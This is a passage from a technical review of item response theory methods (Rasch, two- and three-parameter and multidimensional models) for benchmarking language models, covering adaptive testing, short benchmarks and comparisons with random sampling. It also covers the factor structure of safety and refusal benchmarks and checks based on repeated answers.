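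A better comparison used 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. A held-out language model's average scores split into two clusters, and neither contained its score on the full dataset. The Rasch estimates from the same subsets covered its full-dataset ability. The Rasch model is designed for question sets that differ in difficulty like this, though the comparison included only one held-out language model per dataset.

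The June 2025 post by Truong and colleagues reports a trial of adaptive choice on a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was not used in the calibration. The model answered questions from Civil Comments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive choice gave ability estimates closer to the estimate from all questions than random choice did. This is encouraging, but the trial covers only one model and one dataset, and the estimate from all questions relies on the same calibrated difficulties as the short test. HELM now includes adaptive testing with calibrated difficulties for 22 datasets.

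Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) provide much broader evidence in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, although they used a two-parameter model. They fitted it to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then tested it on checkpoints saved during the training of six other models. With 50 random items, using accuracy to predict a checkpoint's rank on a related benchmark gave an average error of 15.2 places. Using estimated ability instead reduced the error to 11.1, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 8.8. The up-and-down movement of the training curves, relative to their overall rise, fell from 19.1 to 15.7 and then to 6.5 with the same two changes, so adaptive choice brought most of the gain in stability but not in prediction.

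Adaptive tests of 100 MMLU items contained a mislabelled question about once in a hundred tests, whereas random samples contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions each. The adaptive program avoids items with low discrimination, and mislabelled items tend to be among them. A Rasch-based program would lack this protection because the Rasch model has no separate discrimination parameter for each item. A wrong answer key makes an item look hard, so the program would tend to give that item to strong language models.

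Hofmann and colleagues also stopped tests once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one language model on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through. They warn that adaptive testing works less well for a language model stronger than all those in the calibration. The test quickly moves to items that none of the calibration models solved, and the calibration data contain no information about which of these items are harder than others.

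### A benchmark score or an ability

An adaptive test estimates ability, but many evaluators want a language model's percentage score on the full benchmark. If the Rasch model fits, it can convert the ability estimate into that score by averaging the predicted chances of success on all items. A sample chosen to estimate the score should still resemble the benchmark, including its easy questions, whereas a test of ability should leave out questions that the language model is almost certain to get right or wrong.

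An evaluator can check an estimated score by running the remaining questions, but nobody can observe an ability directly, so Krumdick and colleagues judge ability estimates by how well they predict performance on other tasks. Using a multidimensional IRT model and the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items, they predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen questions. They note that the number of questions is a poor measure of cost because a hard reasoning question can cost 60 times as much to run as a short factual one. Choosing items by information per token cut the tokens needed to reach that error from 141,000 to 22,000.

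The best-known short benchmarks are designed to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used a multidimensional two-parameter model rather than the Rasch model. Each language model has several abilities, and each item has a weight for each ability and an overall difficulty. After fitting this model, they clustered the items, using each item's weights and difficulty as coordinates. The item nearest the centre of each cluster becomes an "anchor", and its weight in the estimated score is the cluster's share of the benchmark's items.

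tinyBenchmarks then improves the estimate in two steps. The first estimator, p-IRT, combines the observed answers with the predicted chance of success on every unasked question. With 100 answers on MMLU, more than 99% of the items are predictions, so any bias in the statistical model also biases the estimate. The second, gp-IRT, is a weighted average of p-IRT and the score on the anchors. It gives the anchor score more weight when there are many anchors or when the statistical model predicted earlier language models badly.

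Polo and colleagues took results for 395 language models from a public leaderboard. They used three quarters of the models to choose the anchors and the rest to test the method. With 100 of the about 14,000 MMLU questions, they estimated the full score with an average error of about 2 percentage points. They expected larger errors for much more capable models and for models that fail simple questions but solve complicated ones, a pattern that changes in architecture or training data might produce. They advised updating the anchors and item parameters regularly with answers from newer models.

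### How far random sampling falls behind

An error of 2 points is less impressive when compared with the error from a random sample. If a language model answers 75% of MMLU correctly, its score on 100 random MMLU questions is off by about 3.5 points on average. Random sampling also requires no earlier results.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than simply taking a random sample and using regression to predict the missing answers. When the new language models were more accurate than those used for fitting, none of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average of a random sample. The researchers' own method, which combines predictions with a correction for sampling, did, but its gains were modest. They observe that these methods fail on new language models of unknown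 capability, where evaluators need them most.

In *DISCO*, Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) report a much larger advantage over random sampling. Their method selects the questions on which earlier language models disagree most, then predicts a new model's full score from the probabilities that model assigns to the answer options. They fitted it to models published before 13 January 2024 and tested it on later ones. With 100 MMLU questions, its average error was 1.07 points, against 3.45 for random sampling. Applying gp-IRT gave an error of 2.79 points with random questions and 3.25 with the IRT-based anchors, so the statistical correction helped but the choice of anchors did not.

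However, DISCO needs a large set of earlier results, as well as answer probabilities, which rules out open-ended tasks. With results from only 30 earlier language models, its rankings were worse than those from random sampling. Splitting models by date is also a milder test than extrapolating to stronger models, because a later model is not necessarily better.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, tested subsets of questions from 70 benchmarks, using results from five earlier language models. Random sampling did slightly better than tinyBenchmarks on average, and their method, BestRand, did somewhat better than both. This main comparison puts tinyBenchmarks at a disadvantage, because five language models are far too few to fit its multidimensional IRT model. With hundreds of earlier models available, the methods that learn from past answers improved, and BestRand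 did only about as well as the best of them.

| Test | Random sample | tinyBenchmarks | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO, 100 MMLU questions | 3.45 | 2.08 to 3.25 | 1.07 |
| BestRand, 2% of the items in 44 text benchmarks | 7.37 | 7.45 | 6.27 |
| BestRand, same benchmarks, average over six subset sizes | 3.47 | 3.65 | 2.92 |
| BestRand, fitted on weak and tested on strong language models | 2.02 | 2.46 | 1.74 |

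*Average errors in percentage points.*

Random sampling occasionally produces an unrepresentative subset of questions. Ling and colleagues attribute this risk to language models' tendency to succeed and fail on the same questions. An unusually easy subset therefore raises all their scores, and testing more language models does not average the error away. BestRand draws 128 candidate subsets and keeps the one on which five language models score closest to their average on a larger pool of questions. A shared shift in scores matters less when comparing language models that answered the same subset. An evaluator who knows the item difficulties can also correct for the shift by comparing Rasch abilities instead of average scores.

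## One parameter against two or three

Correcting for difficulty with the Rasch model assumes that questions differ in no other way. The two-parameter model (2PL) also gives each item a discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a is 1 for every item, this is the Rasch model. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a language model's ability rises from 0 to 1. Under the Rasch model, its chance of answering correctly rises from 0.38 to 0.62. With a = 2 the chance rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and with a = 0.5 it rises only from 0.44 to 0.56.

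The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a language model's ability is 3 logits below the difficulty of a four-option question, its chance of answering correctly is about 5% under the Rasch model and about 29% with c = 0.25 and a = 1. With this floor of 25%, the chance at θ = b is 62.5% instead of 50%, so b is the ability at which the chance is halfway between the floor and 100%. The floor, c, is usually called the guessing parameter, but *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* warns that in language models it may also reflect memorized answers, prompting conventions or a preference for certain options.

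### A weighted score

In the 2PL likelihood, θ and the answers appear together only in the factor exp(θ Σ aⱼxⱼ), which replaces the Rasch model's exp(θS). If the evaluator knows the discriminations, the sufficient statistic for θ is therefore a weighted score in which a right answer to item j counts aⱼ points instead of one.

For example, suppose ten items all have difficulty 0, five with discrimination a = 2 and five with a = 0.5. Language model A solves four of the items with a = 2 and two with a = 0.5, while language model B solves two and four. Both score 60%, so the Rasch model gives both an ability of 0.41. The two-parameter model weights each correct answer by a, so A scores 9 out of 12.5 and B scores 6, which give abilities of 0.57 and −0.05.

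*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* gives an example from ATLAS, its 3PL-based testing system. Two language models each answered 83.3% of the items correctly on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, but ATLAS estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6. The paper attributes the gap to the first model's success on harder items. Difficulty alone can't explain it, because it doesn't affect an item's weight under the 2PL, and under the 3PL a right answer to a hard item counts for less, since it may be luck. For a four-option item whose difficulty is 3 logits above the model's ability, a right answer carries only about a sixth of its full weight. The gap must come from other properties of the harder items, most likely their higher discrimination, which the paper also mentions.

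Discrimination matters even more for choosing questions. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), so when ability equals item difficulty, one item with a = 2 gives as much information as sixteen with a = 0.5. An adaptive test can therefore ask far fewer questions by choosing highly discriminating items, if their discriminations are estimated accurately.

The drawback of the 2PL is that an item's discrimination does not cancel when two language models are compared. If their abilities are one logit apart, the odds ratio between them is 2.72 on every Rasch item, but under the 2PL it is 7.39 on an item with a = 2 and 1.65 on one with a = 0.5. Which item is harder can also depend on the language model answering. If both items have difficulty 0.5, a language model at θ = 0 has a 27% chance of answering the a = 2 item correctly and a 44% chance on the a = 0.5 item. At θ =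 1 the chances are 73% and 56%, so the a = 2 item is now the easier one.

### Removing the item or changing the equation

Psychometricians have long disagreed about what to do with items that do not fit the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab calls the two positions prescriptive and descriptive. Rasch's followers hold the prescriptive view, that the model is a standard a test has to meet. On this view, if the same advantage in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39 on one item and 1.65 on another, the items do not share a unit, and adding a parameter describes the problem without fixing it. They think the tester should find out why an item misfits and then repair or remove it.

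On the descriptive view, people write a test to cover a subject, and the equation only summarizes the answers. Removing sound items because their slopes differ changes what the test measures for the sake of mathematical convenience. It can also remove the best items, because an item that separates strong from weak language models unusually well also misfits the Rasch model. A defender of the Rasch model can reply that a very steep curve is suspicious, because the item may reward a second skill that strong language models happen to share, such as following an unusual answer format.

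Both sides would remove an item with a wrong answer key, and evaluators often combine the two approaches. ATLAS, for example, uses the 3PL after removing every item whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. The two sides disagree about sound items with different slopes, where the purpose of the test matters. Equal slopes help an evaluator who wants the gap between two language models to mean the same thing on different sets of questions. An evaluator who wants to rank language models with few questions loses information by ignoring the slopes, but only if there are enough data to estimate them.

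### Whether the data support more parameters

In the March 2025 version of their calibration study, Truong and colleagues found that neither the 2PL nor the 3PL predicted hidden answers better than the Rasch model. They suggest that 32 to 135 language models per dataset were too few. Their measure, AUC, is also rather insensitive to discrimination because it depends mostly on ordering the questions by difficulty.

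Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found clear evidence that slopes differ. They collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, most of which count refusing a harmful request as the right answer. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But two standard criteria for choosing between statistical models gave opposite results on seven of them:

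AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the maximized likelihood, k the number of parameters and n the number of language models. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. Each extra parameter adds 2 points to AIC and, with about 170 language models, about 5.1 to BIC. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, giving each of the 520 items its own discrimination raises 2 ln L by about 2,045, or 3.9 per item. This is enough to justify the extra parameters under AIC but not under BIC.

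| Benchmark | Items | AIC, 1PL minus 2PL | BIC, 1PL minus 2PL | Gain in 2 ln L per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | +1,005 | −632 | 3.9 |
| HarmBench | 296 | +615 | −304 | 4.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | +1,088 | −280 | 4.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | +903 | −1,560 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | 676 | +578 | −1,539 | 2.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | +787 | −3,319 | 2.6 |
| Health-ORSC | 200 | +748 | +125 | 5.7 |
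| TruthfulQA | 817 | +460 | −2,089 | 2.6 |

*Positive differences favour the 2PL.*

If all slopes were equal, giving each item its own slope would still raise 2 ln L by about 1 per item by chance. The actual gains are well above that, so the slopes differ, but there is little evidence about any single item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the BIC result aside, partly because their fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Their stability check shows that some of that variation is estimation error. They split the language models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. In a small sample, an item can separate strong from weak language models perfectly by chance, and its estimated slope then grows without limit.

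The researchers therefore added prior distributions that pull extreme estimates back, which raised retention to 68% and 76%. Part of this rise is automatic, because a strong enough prior would make all slopes equal and bring retention to 100%. The researchers report that the priors left most parameters unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly affected extreme estimates. The 2PL thus describes these benchmarks better than the Rasch model, but without priors, about 170 language models are too few to identify the sharpest items reliably.

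The 3PL, which adds a floor to the probability of passing an item, helped little. It improved AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient grader passed some bad answers, and it never improved BIC. But these benchmarks grade written replies, so the result is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests.

ATLAS compared the 2PL with the 3PL on such tests, using more than 3,000 language models, and the results were mixed. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the 3PL recovered full-benchmark accuracy with an average error of 2.3 percentage points from 48 questions, while the 2PL's error was 4.9 points from 61 questions. The 3PL had the larger error on WinoGrande (4.8 points against 2.5), where a floor for guessing should matter most because blind guessing succeeds half the time. However, the 3PL used only 70 questions there, while the 2PL used 198.

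The Rasch model ranks language models exactly as accuracy does when all of them answer every item, so another ATLAS comparison, between accuracy and 3PL ability, also applies to the Rasch model. Rankings from two random halves of WinoGrande correlated at 0.943 when based on accuracy and 0.981 when based on 3PL ability. On the other four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.002 to 0.011 higher with 3PL ability. With data from thousands of language models, the extra parameters made rankings somewhat more stable.

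### Parameters in translation

If a question's discrimination is a property of the problem it poses, it should stay similar when the question is translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with about 100 language models, all under 20 billion parameters. They used MGSM in 11 languages and Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven, selecting 400 Global MMLU questions per language. They estimated the item parameters separately for each language.

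Within a language, the models with more parameters fitted better. The average loss per answer on MMLU fell from 0.180 under the 1PL to 0.127 under the 2PL and 0.124 under the 3PL. But the researchers computed these losses on the same answers they used to fit the models, and extra parameters nearly always lower the loss on those answers.

They measured agreement between languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language ranks the items in the same order and would average about 0.09 for 11 unrelated orders. On MGSM, W was 0.54 for difficulty under the 1PL but only 0.19 for discrimination under the 2PL. For the floor, it was 0.41. Estimation error does not explain the low W for discrimination, because discriminations estimated from two halves of the language models correlated at 0.61 within a language, while the average correlation between languages was 0.10. An item's discrimination therefore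 seems to depend heavily on its wording in a particular language.

After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the MMLU items were also significantly easier or harder than in English. This weakens the assumption in *The Masked Advantage* that translation leaves difficulty unchanged, although shifts in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged.

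Dhar and colleagues then kept the half of the items with the most information at θ = 0 and compared the accuracy ranking on that half with the ranking on the full test.

| Benchmark and use of the subset | Without IRT | 1PL | 2PL | 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, same language | 0.96 (random items) | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| MMLU, same language | 0.70 (random items) | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.691 |
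| MGSM, another language | 0.954 (items chosen by mean accuracy) | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| MMLU, another language | 0.879 (items chosen by mean accuracy) | 0.877 | 0.777 | 0.729 |

*Rank correlations for language models left out of the fit. The IRT columns give medians.*

The researchers divided MMLU into six subject areas, so the perfect 1.000 comes from subsets of about 33 questions. MMLU's low loss of 0.18 may explain this score. That loss is typical of a question on which about 95% of language models get the same result, so most of these questions probably do little to separate the models. Under the 1PL, they are rated extremely easy or extremely hard, and the selection drops them. If the remaining half contains every question on which the language models differ, the dropped half adds the same number of right answers to every total and cannot change the ranking. A random half would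 lose many of the questions that separate the models, which would explain its 0.70.

The result therefore depends on finding questions that some language models answer correctly and others don't, and a question's mean accuracy shows this about as well as a Rasch fit. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the 2PL and 3PL, because it uses their discriminations to choose the questions but then ranks the language models by unweighted accuracy.

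### Several abilities in one test

Extra item parameters don't help when language models are good at different things. As long as discriminations are positive, the 2PL and 3PL still imply that the more able of two language models has the better chance on every item. Luo and colleagues found a counterexample in Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their totals are close, so a statistical model with one ability would give them nearly equal chances on every item.

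Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places language models and items on a map and subtracts the distance between them from the Rasch log-odds:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b − distance

In a test on 100 language models, the map improved the prediction of hidden answers even after the researchers had accounted for how well each model did on particular tasks and on items with particular correct answers. They also estimated how much each model's score depended on doing better when some answers were correct than when others were. Versions of Phi and DeepSeek differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761 items, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. When the researchers removed the effect of which answer was correct, Phi fell from 396th to 814th of 1,348 models, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

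The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 language models, removing such effects lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on the options' text from 0.98 to 0.88.

Safety benchmarks also measure several abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability on each of their eight benchmarks and analysed the correlations across 134 language models. One common factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Language models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If negative discriminations were allowed, a single scale of readiness to refuse could cover these benchmarks, but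 it could not also cover truthfulness, whose correlation with refusal strictness was only 0.01. The third factor is less certain, since some of the criteria for choosing the number of factors supported two.

In September 2026, *BenchMIRT*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also found two main dimensions, but different ones: safety and general reasoning. It is a multidimensional IRT model fitted to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, followed reasoning much more closely than safety. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, also followed reasoning much more closely, but in the opposite direction, because its scoring rewards a language model for refusing or failing to provide that knowledge. The dimensions such an analysis finds depend on the benchmarks it includes.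 Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only safety benchmarks and found divisions within safety.

In Truong and colleagues' data, too, giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset improved prediction, whereas extra item parameters did not.

### Asking the same question many times

All these comparisons infer chances of success mainly from single answers. An evaluator who collects repeated answers from a language model can instead estimate its chance of success on each question directly and check whether ability and difficulty combine additively. Stanford AIMS Lab bases this check on additive conjoint measurement, a theory Luce and Tukey published in 1964. The check uses only the order of the chances, so it does not assume a logistic curve.

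If ability and difficulty are additive, the language models must rank in the same order on every item, and the items must rank in the same order for every language model. Under the 2PL, the order of the items can differ between language models, as it did for the sharp and blunt items in the earlier example. If each language model in that example answered each item 100 times, for 400 queries in all, both of the 17-point gaps would be about 2.5 times their standard error.

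A stricter condition, double cancellation, involves three language models and three items. The chances in this hypothetical table violate it:

| Language model | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Strong | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The models rank in the same order on every item, and the items rank in the same order for every model. The weak model does better on the medium item (0.45) than the middling model does on the hard item (0.40), so the gap in difficulty between those items must be larger than the gap in ability between those models. Similarly, the middling model does better on the easy item (0.80) than the strong model does on the medium item (0.75), so the difficulty gap between medium and easy must be larger than the ability gap between middling and strong. If ability and difficulty add, the two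 difficulty gaps together must be larger than the two ability gaps together, and the weak model should do better on the easy item than the strong model does on the hard item. But the weak model's chance is 0.60 and the strong model's is 0.65, so no set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever the shape of the curve. An evaluator would need up to 780 repeats per cell to make each of these five-point differences twice its standard error.

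Passing these checks would not establish the Rasch model, because a normal curve would also pass, as would equal slopes with the same guessing floor on every item. The evaluator would still have to check that the gap in log-odds between two language models is the same on every item.

Repeated answers might also be evidence against any statistical model with a single ability. A language model may know one fact but not another of equal difficulty, and so answer one question correctly every time and the other never. With one answer to each, the difference could be attributed to chance under the Rasch model, but repeats would show that it is not chance. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated Do-Not-Answer on the same language models, the result changed on a median of only 2.8% of items. If the chance of success on an item were 90%, two runs would differ 18% of the time. But they set the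 sampling temperature to zero, which suppresses most of the variation this test needs. On TruthfulQA, where the grader was sensitive to small changes in an answer, the median was 25%. An evaluator would therefore also have to separate grading errors from the language model's chance of success.
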